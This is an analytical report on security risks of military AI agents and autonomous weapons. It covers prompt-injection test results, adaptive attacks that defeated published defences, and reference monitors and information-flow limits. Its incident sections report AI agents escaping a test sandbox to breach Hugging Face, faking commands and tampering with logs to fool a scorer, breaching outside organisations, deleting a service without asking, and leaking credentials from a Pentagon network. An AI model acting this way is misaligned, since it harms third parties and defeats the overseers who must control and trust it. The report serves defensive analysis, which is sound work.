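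The 464 participants made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ran from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models weren't reliably more resistant. One family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, which suggests that the models share a weakness in how they follow instructions.

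These rates don't predict how often attacks will succeed in the field. The participants could see the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound for attacks in a single exchange. They didn't test longer attacks, in which an adversary adapts to the agent's replies. Even a low rate can result in successful attacks, since an agent may read thousands of outside messages a day and an attacker can send many of them.

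Newer models resist prompt injection better. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces test results in which attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, compared with 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic published these results about its own product, although the security company Gray Swan built the test that produced the 2.0% figure.

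The agent's working environment can matter as much as the model. VentureBeat reports that an attack on the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 failed all 200 times in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. A military buyer would need such figures for each model in the setting where it will be used, but often can't get them. According to VentureBeat's comparison of safety documents from spring 2026, Anthropic had published injection tests for four settings, OpenAI and Meta for one each, and Google for none.

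### How small risks add up

If an agent has probability p of being compromised at each step, and the steps are independent, the probability of at least one compromise in n steps is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If an attack has a 1% chance of succeeding at each step where an agent encounters hostile material, the chance that at least one attack succeeds is about 10% over ten such steps and 63% over 100. These steps may be a small share of the agent's work. The calculation assumes that the outcomes are independent.

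Tests with repeated attempts show how badly that assumption can fail. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a success rate for strong attacks of 4.7% on a single attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. The table compares these figures, and those for later Claude models, with the formula's predictions from the first-attempt rate.

| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Prediction if independent |
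|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | almost 100% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

The measured figures are all lower than the predictions, probably because almost every attack fails in some scenarios while attacks soon succeed in others. In the 2026 competition, participants broke Opus 4.5 in only 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the published results.

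The same dependence also makes large failures more likely. Suppose that 100 supply agents each have a 1% chance of compromise. If their failures are independent, there is a 63% chance that at least one fails and virtually no chance that all of them do. If they run the same model and read the same poisoned notice, there might be only a 1% chance of any failure, but all 100 would then fail together. An air force can cope with one compromised supply agent much more easily than with 100 at once.

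Using a different model as a check helps less than one might hope, because attacks that beat one model often work on others. Dziemian and colleagues tried the 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 on the other models, and they worked between 44% and 81% of the time. Two models that each failed 1% of the time would both fail once in 10,000 cases if their failures were independent, but once in 200 if the second failed half the time whenever the first did. The Five Eyes guidance recommends that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, but the possibility of shared failures is a reason not to count each agent as an independent safeguard.

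The steps within a single task are also not independent. Once an agent has stored a false note or accepted a false instruction, its later steps start from that error. An attacker who sees what failed can improve the next attempt, so the risk at each step may rise over time.

### What happened when researchers attacked the defences

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (users' own attempts to get around a model's rules). Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero. Many such evaluations use a fixed list of known attacks, so they don't test whether a defence would stop new ones.

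Nasr and colleagues designed attacks for each defence instead. Their software proposed an attack, scored the result, kept the promising versions and changed them for another try. They also held a competition with more than 500 human participants. The attack success rate exceeded 90% against most of the defences. Prompt Sandwiching, one of the defences, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model returns to its proper task. Spotlighting uses special markers to help the model tell trusted text from untrusted text. Against these two defences, the success rate was as low as 1% with the fixed attacks and above 95% with the adaptive ones.

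The researchers gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, for some attacks, full access to the model. A foreign intelligence service could afford the computers, but it would get little feedback from an agent on a closed military network. It might instead practise on the commercial version of the same model and hope that the attack carries over, as many attacks did in the 2026 competition. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) notes that adaptive testing of defences for web agents is still limited in scope, so it is worth asking who chose the attacks behind a vendor's near-zero figure.

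### Putting the limits outside the model

If a model may follow a hostile instruction, the surrounding system can block the resulting action. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats an app. The model can request any action, but a separate program called a reference monitor compares each request with a written policy and allows or blocks it. The monitor must be simple enough to check thoroughly, and the agent must not be able to bypass it.

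For the supply agent, the policy might allow orders of up to ten gearboxes from three named suppliers, with delivery only to listed bases, and require a person to approve any cancellation. An injected comment could still cause the model to request delivery to the attacker's warehouse, but the monitor would block the request, whatever the comment said, because the address is not on the list.

A second mechanism, information-flow control, tracks data after the agent has read it. The system labels each item by source and sensitivity, then uses the labels to decide where the agent may send its output. For example, a rule could prevent anything based on a deployment plan from reaching a supplier. An agent may need both the plan and the supplier's email address, so controlling access to each separately wouldn't prevent a leak.

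This protection can also block legitimate actions. During a war, the only available gearboxes might come from a supplier that isn't on the list, and the agent would have to stop until someone changed the policy. Information-flow control can be even stricter. Because a language model mixes everything it reads, a cautious system has to treat the output as influenced by every input. Once the agent has read one untrusted email and one secret plan, everything it writes would count as both untrusted and secret, and the system might have to block nearly all of its useful actions. People can approve exceptions, but frequent requests take time and encourage them to click "approve" without reading.

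Someone also has to write the policy. "No more than ten gearboxes" is easy to enforce, but "do not share sensitive information" requires judging what is sensitive in each case. A second language model could make that judgement, but it could also be fooled. According to the paper, translating ordinary instructions into rules that a computer can reliably enforce is an unsolved problem.

Limits outside the model cap the damage from a bad decision, but even a perfect monitor would allow a harmful action that falls within the rules. If the false stock count leads the agent to order no gearboxes, it is still under the limit of ten. To catch this, the policy would need another rule, such as requiring a physical count whenever stock appears to jump tenfold.

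Another objection is that capable agents will find gaps in any containment. OpenAI's agents did so when they used a shared software service to get around network restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The paper argues that this containment violated established principles, since the shared service could make outside connections on the agents' behalf. That is fair, but a well-resourced AI developer still failed to apply those principles, and a defence ministry with many old, connected systems may not find it any easier.

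Outside limits still seem well justified, mainly because they don't depend on predicting the attack. A more resistant model reduces how often the monitor has to intervene, so an armed force has good reason to want both.

### Are these risks new in kind?

The agent literature offers considerable support for Kunertova's position that military AI has no fundamentally new kinds of vulnerability and differs in its consequences. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses 11 real attacks, each of which breaks at least one established security principle, and most of which involve an agent with more access than it needed. The Five Eyes agencies likewise describe AI systems as fundamentally IT systems and advise organisations to protect them within their existing security programmes. On this view, treating agents as unprecedented could do harm, because a force might buy a novel AI filter before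 it has removed unnecessary permissions.

The opposing argument compares prompt injection with SQL injection, a database fault in which a program treats a user's text as part of a command. Programmers can fix SQL injection because database languages have exact rules for what counts as a command, which ordinary language lacks. "Send ten gearboxes to the northern base" is a fact in a history of past orders and an instruction in an officer's email, and an agent must tell which it is from context that an attacker can influence. The NCSC warns that prompt injection may therefore never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection. Kim and colleagues go further and call the security challenges of agents fundamentally different from those of traditional software.

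Much of this disagreement depends on what "kind" means. If it refers to what the attacker achieves, Kunertova is right, since theft, sabotage and the misuse of borrowed authority are all old. Prompt injection is different, at least for now, if the word refers to whether defenders know how to remove the fault. Kunertova acknowledges in her report that prompting in natural language gives adversaries more ways to reach a system, so the two sides are closer than their headlines suggest. A language model that provably kept instructions and data apart would settle much of the dispute in her favour. Opus 5's low failure rate on known tests is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the model can do this.

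An administrator who discovers SQL injection can normally fix it by correcting the program, but a new version of a model may stop a known prompt injection attack and leave others open. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, the NCSC advises that if a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, "it may not be a good use case for LLMs" (large language models). The risk is probably tolerable for an agent that drafts staff papers, but probably not for one that can cancel an air force's orders for spare parts without human approval.

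## What have AI agents with access to real systems done so far?

Armed forces run AI agents on real networks, mostly to draft documents and search for intruders. As of November 2026, no approved military agent was publicly known to have caused a security breach. But civilian agents have broken into real organisations, usually while their developers were testing them. An unapproved agent also reportedly leaked passwords from a Pentagon network.

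### Office agents on GenAI.mil

By mid-April 2026, users of GenAI.mil had run its 103,000 agents in 1.1 million sessions, according to Breaking Defense. A session is one person using one agent once, so each agent had run about 11 times on average. A few popular agents probably account for much of the use, and many others may be little more than experiments, so the number of agents is a poor measure of the risk.

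What the agents can read and change matters more. They are authorised for Impact Level 5, a cloud security level for unclassified work, which can still involve sensitive data. The Department of War advertises agents that write memos from images containing controlled unclassified information, which the government restricts but does not classify. Other agents analyse financial data. Officials' examples are mostly drafts and analyses, so a person could catch an error before it causes harm. It is unclear how many of the agents can change anything beyond their own output.

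GenAI.mil grew from 1.2 million users in April, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026), to 1.7 million by July, according to Edwards's *Cameron Stanley* (2026). It began with Google's Gemini, and the Pentagon announced the addition of ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August, as Vincent reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026). Security staff now have models from several companies to test instead of one.

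Staff are also under pressure to use the platform. Jacob Glassman, a Pentagon research official, told DefenseScoop that leaders were "cattle-driving" work onto it after the department lost many experienced people. He said one short-staffed team used it to write a report for Congress in about a week, and he called the report the team's best in five years. But a short-staffed team may also have fewer people to check the draft.

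The Pentagon plans to take GenAI.mil to higher classification levels, where a leak would do more damage, though its agents would not necessarily gain more power. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, former Pentagon official Lauren Kahn describes the department's classified use of Anthropic's Claude as closer to a chatbot than a free-roaming agent. Claude had no connection to "effectors", a military term for equipment that acts on the world, such as weapons.

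### Task Force Lexington

U.S. Army Cyber Command (ARCYBER) runs, defends and attacks computer networks. In April 2026 it set up Task Force Lexington, a team of about ten people, to build agents for specific cyber jobs. DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’* reported in August that the command had 17 "agentic mission elements" and that its agents searched the Pentagon's network every day. Some agents also worked as a red team, attacking their own side's systems to find weaknesses. By October, the task force had planned a Cyber Protection Team made up entirely of agents to defend networks against intruders.

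Army Cyber Command (ARCYBER) trains AI agents much as it trains soldiers. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, says in AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI* that each agent has a defined job and a qualification record. According to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026), agents work first in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and then on the Army's part of the Pentagon network. People check the agents' work and retrain them after mistakes.

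Giving each agent a narrow job limits the damage it can do, but a commander can probably infer less from an agent's qualification than from a soldier's. A language model might obey an instruction hidden in a log file, which a trained analyst would not do. The risk is greater for agents that look for intruders, because intruders can choose the file names and write some of the log entries that these agents read. Since their job is to search for traces of intruders, they may encounter hostile text more often than an office agent does.

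Eubank's descriptions of human oversight differ. In August, he told the AFCEA audience that humans were "in and on the loop" every day. In October, MeriTalk quoted him saying that all work had a human in the loop, but also that each team of agents checks in with its human team daily. A person who approves every action can stop a mistake before it happens, while a daily check may find it many hours later. Perhaps people approve network changes in advance and review routine searches afterwards, which would be reasonable because a search that changes nothing can do less harm.

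In October, Eubank also said that none of the agents "have strayed to this point". This is useful evidence, but he was describing his own programme and didn't say how many missions the agents had completed. If missions are independent, agents that stray on 3% of them would have about a 5% chance of completing 100 without straying, and agents that stray on 1% would have a 37% chance. A hundred clean missions would therefore be good evidence against a rate of 3% or more, but would not rule out 1%. These figures also assume that someone notices every case.

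ARCYBER plans to loosen the agents' limits gradually if they perform well. Good performance under tight limits is weaker evidence of how the agents will behave under looser ones, because they will be able to do things they could not do before. The command has avoided commercial frontier models (the most capable ones), partly because of cost and concerns about governance. Less capable models may be less likely to find their own way to break into a system, but the newest commercial models have improved the most at resisting prompt injection.

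Besides planning to use AI agents for defence, the military is trying to deploy autonomous agents to hack adversaries, according to documents reported in *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026). If an offensive agent attacked the wrong computer, the Army might be unable to repair the damage, because the computer would belong to someone else.

### Project Griffin and the step from detection to response

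ARCYBER already has predictive tools for cyber defence. Its Panoptic Junction platform detects malicious activity with a success rate of roughly 90%, according to The Vanguard USA. The U.S. Army's *Forging the Future* describes another tool, GHOSTCREW, which predicts attack paths for red teams and recommends what to do next. People decide whether to act on the output of either tool.

Project Griffin would let software take that step. The Army wants a system called the Intelligent Response and Orchestration Node (IRON) to read data from network sensors and respond to attacks. It received more than 100 proposals and chose Amazon Web Services (AWS) and World Wide Technology for a $2.6 million pilot, as Harper (2026) reported in *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative*. World Wide Technology is working with Crogl to connect agents to the tools and data that cyber teams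 use.

DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* describes the Army's requirements for IRON. The system would have seven types of response, from temporary firewall blocks to fixes for software flaws, and would carry them out through existing security tools. Administrators could set how confident the system must be before it takes a given level of action. They would also have a switch to stop the more serious pending actions within seconds, a way to undo commands, and a complete record of every action.

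Suppose a detector examines 100,000 network events in a day, of which 20 are malicious. It catches 18 of them, or 90%, but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless events, or about 100, so only 15% of its 118 alerts are real. An analyst using a predictive tool would waste time on the false alarms, whereas an agent that acted on every alert would make about 100 mistaken blocks, perhaps including one on a logistics server. A stricter confidence setting would reduce these mistakes but let more attackers through. The 90% figure for Panoptic Junction does not show how many mistakes IRON would make, because it does not include a false-alarm rate.

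An enemy could also deliberately make a healthy server look compromised, which might cause the Army's own agent to cut it off. The undo function could restore the connection, but by then a unit could have gone hours without access to its supply orders. Wayne Sok, an Army official who manages defensive cyber products, told DefenseScoop that vulnerable agents could leave the Army more exposed than before.

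The main argument for accepting this risk is speed. Earlier in 2026, 15 technology companies helped the Pentagon work through a scenario in which an adversary launched thousands of autonomous attacks at once. In such an attack, a predictive tool would give analysts a list of threats too long to handle in time. Automatic blocks seem easiest to justify when they are brief, reversible and limited to unimportant machines. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, says the agents' responses will stay within limits that a human operator sets. But in October, the Army was still deciding which actions to allow.

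### Break-ins and mistakes by civilian agents

The best-documented break-in by AI agents took place in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its agents' ability to attack computer systems. The test environment was meant to isolate them, but they gained access to the internet. They then used exposed passwords belonging to users of Hugging Face, the AI hosting company, to compromise parts of its production systems between 11 and 13 July. AND Magazine's *Part 2*, drawing on the company's account and outside investigations, reports that about 700 agents took part.

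Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). AND Magazine reports that OpenAI detected the attack on 19 July, eight days after it began. In mid-July, OpenAI could therefore have said in good faith that none of its agents had acted outside their limits.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the test's automated scorer worked. According to AND Magazine, investigators found faked commands in roughly 7% of the transcripts they reviewed, and also found attempts to tamper with logs. The deception targeted the scorer, not people, but it could still mislead an investigator. *July’s breakout at OpenAI was far more complex than initially realized* (Croxton,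 2026) also describes agents disguising their actions. IRON's record of agent actions should therefore come from separate software that the agents cannot alter.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had also breached three organisations that were not part of its tests. It said the breaches occurred during wrongly configured evaluations dating back to April. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that a malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems.

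In another Anthropic test, which did not involve hacking, a model had to fill in a practice copy of a government form. The copy did not work, so the model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the real U.S. State Department website between May and August. TecnoAndroid's *Claude Code nella rete del Pentagono per due mesi, Accenture nega* reports that the department processed none of them and found no compromise of its systems.

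Breaking Defense describes a commercial case in which an AWS agent called Kiro reportedly deleted a software service it was supposed to upgrade, without asking anyone, and caused a 13-hour outage. Kiro already had permission to delete the service, so it did not need to escape from a test or steal a password. An outage is easier to notice than a copied password or quiet access to another company's server.

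These incidents can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody knows how many agents ran without trouble. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, provides a better starting point. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 test runs, all of them in 10 runs (about 8%). The sample is small, but the clustering fits the idea that one bad step makes another more likely. A difficult task may also raise the risk. Tucker (2026), in *AI agents conspired to hack into networks and steal data*, reports on an experiment in which agents with hard missions forged identities and tried to cover up what they had done.

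### A contractor's agent on a Pentagon network

The closest public case to a breach by a military agent involves software that the Pentagon had not approved. In October 2026, WIRED reported that an Accenture contractor had connected a personal account for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to a Pentagon system that several intelligence agencies use. The system was on NIPRNet, the Pentagon's unclassified network. The Vanguard USA's *Contractor's Claude agent ran on a DOD network, WIRED says* reports that the contractor gave the agent login details so it could write code and create cloud servers automatically. The login details gave the agent administrative access and bypassed the security controls of the normal login process.

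The agent appears to have sent the contractor's login details, other passwords and a map of NIPRNet to an outside website. It reportedly ran for about two months before anyone identified it. IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System* adds that a U.S. standards agency had flagged the website as high-risk because of a flaw that could let attackers inject instructions into a coding agent. No public evidence shows that anyone exploited the flaw in this case or that the agent reached classified information.

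These claims are less certain than those about Hugging Face, where the company responsible published its own account. WIRED relied on unnamed sources, the Pentagon declined to comment, and Accenture said an independent investigation had found the allegations without merit. However, Accenture did not say who carried out the investigation or whether its denial covered the connection itself.

If the report is right, the approval of GenAI.mil's agents would not have prevented the leak, because the contractor used a different agent. Removing that agent might not have ended the danger either, because it wrote code for the system, and programmers often test tools on NIPRNet before moving them to classified networks. Jake Williams, a former National Security Agency hacker, warned that malicious code could behave normally on the unclassified network and cause harm only after the move.

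### What applies to military networks?

The civilian tests probably overstate the danger from most military agents. OpenAI was testing the ability to attack, Anthropic's evaluations had configuration errors, and some tests ran with safeguards switched off. An agent that drafts reports on GenAI.mil has no similar task and may have no tools it could use in an attack, so the 8% rate from the UK tests would be a poor estimate of how often it will misbehave.

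ARCYBER's red-team agents and the planned offensive agents are closer to OpenAI's, because they also need the skills to break into systems and their work involves looking for weaknesses. The Kiro case applies more widely, because any agent with permission to delete or reconfigure something can do so by mistake. IRON's undo function could reverse some of these mistakes if someone notices them.

A misbehaving agent is in some ways easier to detect on a military network, because the Army already monitors its networks closely and unusual behaviour is easier to recognise in an agent with a narrow job. However, Hugging Face disclosed the July attack before OpenAI detected what its agents had done, and when an Army agent damages an Army system, there may be no outside victim to report it. The information at risk is also more sensitive, since a map of a military network could help an enemy choose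 what to attack in a war.

Secrecy makes the lack of known military breaches less reassuring. Ekonomist's *ABD'de bankalar ve enerji şirketlerine "yapay zeka saldırısını bildir" çağrısı* reports that AI companies often disclosed incidents weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had exposed them. Those researchers cannot examine a classified network, and the armed forces may classify the details of a fault to keep them from an enemy. A White House task force is working on national standards for how AI developers report incidents, but reports to the government would not necessarily become public.

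A predictive tool in the same position could only have produced a wrong report. If OpenAI had been testing software that ranks likely network weaknesses, the worst result would have been a bad ranking. A forecasting program on NIPRNet could not have sent passwords to a website, because it would have had no passwords and no way to send them. A predictive tool in Kiro's place might have recommended deleting the service, but an engineer could have refused.

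However, keeping the software away from the controls does not protect the data it uses. In November 2026, attackers breached Cloud One, an Air Force platform that holds logistics and maintenance records, according to tv3.lt's *Įsilaužta į JAV karinių oro pajėgų debesų kompiuterijos sistemą*. The investigation is continuing, so it is too early to blame an AI agent. Maintenance forecasts depend on records like these, which could be stolen whether or not agents are in use.

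## What happens when a deployed system loses contact with its operators?

When a predictive tool loses its connection, people have to manage without its advice, but a system that acts on its own output may carry on under its last instructions with nobody able to correct or recall it. Enemies jam radio links to cause such failures, so designers have to choose in advance what the system will do if it loses contact.

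### How jamming breaks a control link

A remotely piloted drone usually depends on two radio links. One carries the pilot's commands to the drone, and the other carries video back. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies, and if the noise is strong enough, the drone's receiver can't pick out the commands.

In open air, a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance it travels. If the pilot and the jammer use similar antennas, the strength of the noise relative to the commands, measured at the drone, is:

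(P_J / P_C) × (d_C / d_J)²

P_J and P_C are the transmitting powers of the jammer and the pilot's control station, and d_J and d_C are their distances from the drone. Suppose the target is 10 km from the pilot and has a jammer beside it that is as powerful as the control station. When the drone is halfway to the target, the noise and the commands are equally strong. When it is 1 km from the target, the noise is 81 times as strong as the commands. The pilot is therefore most likely to lose control on the final approach, when accurate steering matters most.

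Engineers can make jamming harder by using a radio that changes frequency many times a second, which forces the jammer to spread its power over a wide band. A more powerful transmitter also helps, although it makes the pilot easier to locate. Engineers can also make the drone less dependent on the link by letting onboard software do some of the steering. According to the Institute for the Study of War, Ukraine worked on machine vision partly because drones were losing their signal before they reached their targets.

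Software that guides a drone on its final approach only helps if the drone gets close enough to see the target. The head of a Ukrainian drone company complained in 2024 that Russia had placed its jammers along the front line instead of near the targets, so pilots struggled to stay connected from launch. The software also has to navigate for much of the flight when jammers are placed this way.

Drones can also withstand jamming without autonomy. Both sides started using drones that unwind an optical fibre behind them, because radio noise doesn't affect a signal inside a cable. The pilot keeps full control, though the cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break.

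Satellite links are another option, but an outside party may control them. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, August 21, 2026* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that Ukraine was seeking approval to use drones with Starlink, the satellite internet service, up to 200 km inside Russia. A drone that depends on such approval can lose its link even if no one jams it.

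### A forecast, a piloted drone and an autonomous one

If an air base loses its connection to the distant data centre that produces its maintenance forecasts, maintainers can work from the last forecast they downloaded and from scheduled inspections. Gearboxes wear slowly, so a forecast that is six hours old is still nearly as good as a new one. The data in a tool that tracks incoming aircraft would be out of date within minutes, but the software would do nothing harmful by itself.

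A remotely piloted drone with no autonomy may drift, land or crash when the link fails. Its operators lose the aircraft and the mission, and the enemy may recover the wreck. The damage is normally limited to these losses because the drone can't look for another target.

An autonomous drone that loses contact with its operators continues its mission, which is the main reason to build one. The mission succeeds despite jamming if the target is still valid and the software works. Otherwise, the drone may complete an attack that its operators would have cancelled.

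Office agents complicate this comparison because they usually run in a data centre, far from any jammer. Suppose a supply officer at a forward base starts an agent and then loses the connection. The agent can still use its accounts and tools, so it may keep ordering parts while the one person who has noticed a mistake can't stop it. A model in a data centre can therefore also run without human control, unless someone else has the authority and knowledge to intervene.

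### What the link carried besides steering

Even a vehicle that can drive itself relies on its link to operators for other functions, and losing each one creates a different security problem.

| The link carried | Without it | How an enemy can benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Operators can't see the system's position, faults or unusual behaviour | Tampering may go unnoticed |
| Recall | Nobody can end the mission early | A mistake the enemy has caused continues until a built-in limit stops it |
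| Changed orders | The system follows the old plan | The enemy can prepare for a plan that its opponent has already abandoned |
| Revoked permissions | Stolen keys and accounts still work | A captured radio can pass as a friendly one |
| Software fixes | Known flaws stay open | An attack that worked yesterday still works |
| Fresh data | Maps and lists of friendly positions go out of date | The system may mistake friendly troops for the enemy |
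| Logs | Records stay on the device | The enemy may alter or destroy the evidence of an attack |

Permissions are especially hard to revoke when vehicles are out of contact. Suppose the enemy captures a radio with a valid key at noon, and headquarters cancels the key ten minutes later. Connected vehicles will reject the radio's messages, but any that lost contact at noon will still accept them because they never received the cancellation. The enemy could therefore jam the long-distance link and use the captured radio nearby to send false orders.

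Keys that expire unless headquarters renews them would limit the danger from a captured radio. With a four-hour expiry, the radio would stop working within four hours of its last renewal. But the vehicles' own keys would expire too, so four hours of jamming could leave them unable to talk even to one another. Shortening the expiry therefore improves protection against theft but makes the vehicles more vulnerable to jamming.

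Logs are easier to protect, because software can link each entry mathematically to the one before it, which makes a later change obvious when someone checks the record. But if the vehicle burns, investigators may have only the last report it sent before losing contact.

### 1,200 decisions under old orders

Imagine 50 autonomous vehicles that lose contact for six hours. Each makes four consequential decisions an hour, such as whether to cross a bridge or treat an approaching car as a threat:

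50 × 6 × 4 = 1,200 decisions

If the vehicles make decisions at a steady rate, the information from headquarters will be three hours old on average when they use it. This may not matter if nothing has changed. But if headquarters changes the orders after two hours, the vehicles will make 400 decisions before the change and 800 after it. If the new orders would have altered one in 50 of the later decisions, the vehicles will make 16 that their commanders no longer want.

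These mistakes will probably be similar across all 50 vehicles, because the vehicles have the same software and old orders. If friendly engineers have mined a bridge since noon, every vehicle whose route crosses it could make the same error. Human drivers out of radio contact would also have old orders, but one of them might see the engineers at work and stop to ask.

A designer could cap the number of decisions a vehicle makes without contact. A limit of three per vehicle would reduce the total from 1,200 to 150. However, each vehicle would reach its limit in 45 minutes, so jamming contact for that long would stop the whole fleet.

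Armed forces have long used weapons they can't recall, including artillery shells and many missiles. War on the Rocks argues that talk of humans "in the loop" wrongly suggests continuous oversight, which even conventional weapons lack, and that the human judgement that matters comes before a weapon is deployed. This argument is fair for a single missile on a short flight but less convincing for a vehicle that operates for hours, because the person who gave the order had to foresee many more situations.

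### Choosing what a cut-off system does

An enemy can jam a few drones and watch how they respond, so a designer should assume that the enemy will learn what the drones are programmed to do when they lose contact.

The simplest rule is for the system to stop when it loses contact. A supply agent can cancel its remaining steps, and a ground vehicle can brake. This prevents new mistakes, but it also lets an enemy stop the system by jamming its communications. Jamming could halt a column on an open road, where artillery could destroy it. An aircraft would have to land, possibly on enemy ground.

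Many commercial drones return to their launch point by default when they lose contact, which may save the aircraft and often restores the link on the way. An enemy can follow a returning drone to find its crew, or wait along the route. It might also use false navigation signals to lead the drone somewhere else.

A jammed drone can circle in case the jamming is brief. Circling uses up its battery and makes it an easier target, and the drone still needs another rule for when the battery runs low.

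A system that loses contact can finish the task its operator approved, which keeps the original human decision in place. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes how earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American attack drone, could pursue a target the operator had selected even after losing the data link. But the scene may change after approval. In a hypothetical case from the same article, a brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. It's unclear whether the approval still covers each tank, or whether the swarm could tell which tanks belonged to the original formation. An enemy could exploit this by waiting for the approval, jamming the link and then driving the target into a crowded street.

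If a system is free to continue its mission and choose new targets after losing contact, jamming no longer stops the mission. But jamming can cut off the operators who might have recognised a decoy or noticed civilians nearby. An enemy with good decoys might even prefer the system to operate without them.

None of these rules works against every enemy, but a designer can combine them. An armed vehicle might keep driving after losing contact, fire only at targets that a person approved in the last ten minutes, and return after an hour. The enemy could still use jamming to stop it from attacking anything new. For most ground vehicles, that limitation seems acceptable in order to avoid unsupervised attacks. It would be harder to accept for a system that shoots down incoming missiles, since the people it protects could die if it holds fire.

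### Why "stop and ask a human" fails

The Five Eyes agencies' advice to get human approval for high-stakes actions is sensible for an agent in an office. If the supply agent proposes cancelling an order for ten gearboxes while the analyst is at lunch, the cancellation can wait an hour.

Asking an operator and waiting for a reply works only if the link is up, someone is free to answer, and waiting is safe. A drone over the front line may meet none of these conditions. If it has ten minutes of battery left, it will come down within that time even if no one replies.

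The designer must also decide whether a system that requests approval for an attack and receives no reply should proceed or hold fire. By jamming the request, an enemy can cause the attack to go ahead under the first rule or block it under the second. Adding a timer only changes how long the enemy has to keep jamming.

People can instead approve actions in advance. Before launch, a commander might approve attacks on one named radar station, within a two-kilometre square, for the next 30 minutes, using no more than two munitions. The software can check these limits without contacting anyone. As with an office agent's reference monitor, though, an action can stay within the limits and still be wrong, for example if a civilian car is inside the square.

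### What U.S. Directive 3000.09 requires

Directive 3000.09 is the U.S. policy on autonomy in weapons. Its current public text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), has no separate rule for lost communications. It requires tests and training to give enough confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements "within a timeframe and geographic area", and within other relevant limits, consistent with the intentions of its commander and operator. A weapon that can't do this must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement".

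A weapon that loses contact with its operators may continue an engagement while it remains within the intended area and time. If it can't stay within those limits, it has to end the engagement, because that is the only option available without a link.

The directive also lists jamming and "communications degradation" among the causes of failure, and requires designers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. Human Rights Watch (2023) notes that the list repeats one from the 2012 version. Under the 2023 text, however, minimising failure means reducing the risk of unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still meeting mission objectives, so it doesn't bar a weapon from engaging.

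The Department of Defense's 2012 version was more explicit. It required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that, "in the event of degraded or lost communications", they would not select and attack targets that an authorised person had not already chosen. This clause is no longer in force, though some descriptions of U.S. policy may still rely on it.

The practical difference may be small. Under the current text, a semi-autonomous weapon is one intended to attack only targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. A weapon that switched to choosing its own targets after losing contact would have an autonomous mode, so it would generally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. Software that homes in on a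 target the operator has already selected doesn't trigger the review.

The directive may leave a gap for supervised weapons. It exempts some autonomous defences from senior review if an operator can intervene, including networked defences away from the base they protect. If jamming cuts that network, the operator can't intervene, and only the general rules about limits and failures remain. The directive also excludes unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities and anything that isn't a weapon, so it has no rules for what a reconnaissance drone or a supply agent should do without a link.

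A White House memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive, according to Just Security. *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) covered the president's order on 8 June, so the deadline probably fell in early September. The 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version, though the Pentagon could have finished the review without publishing the result.

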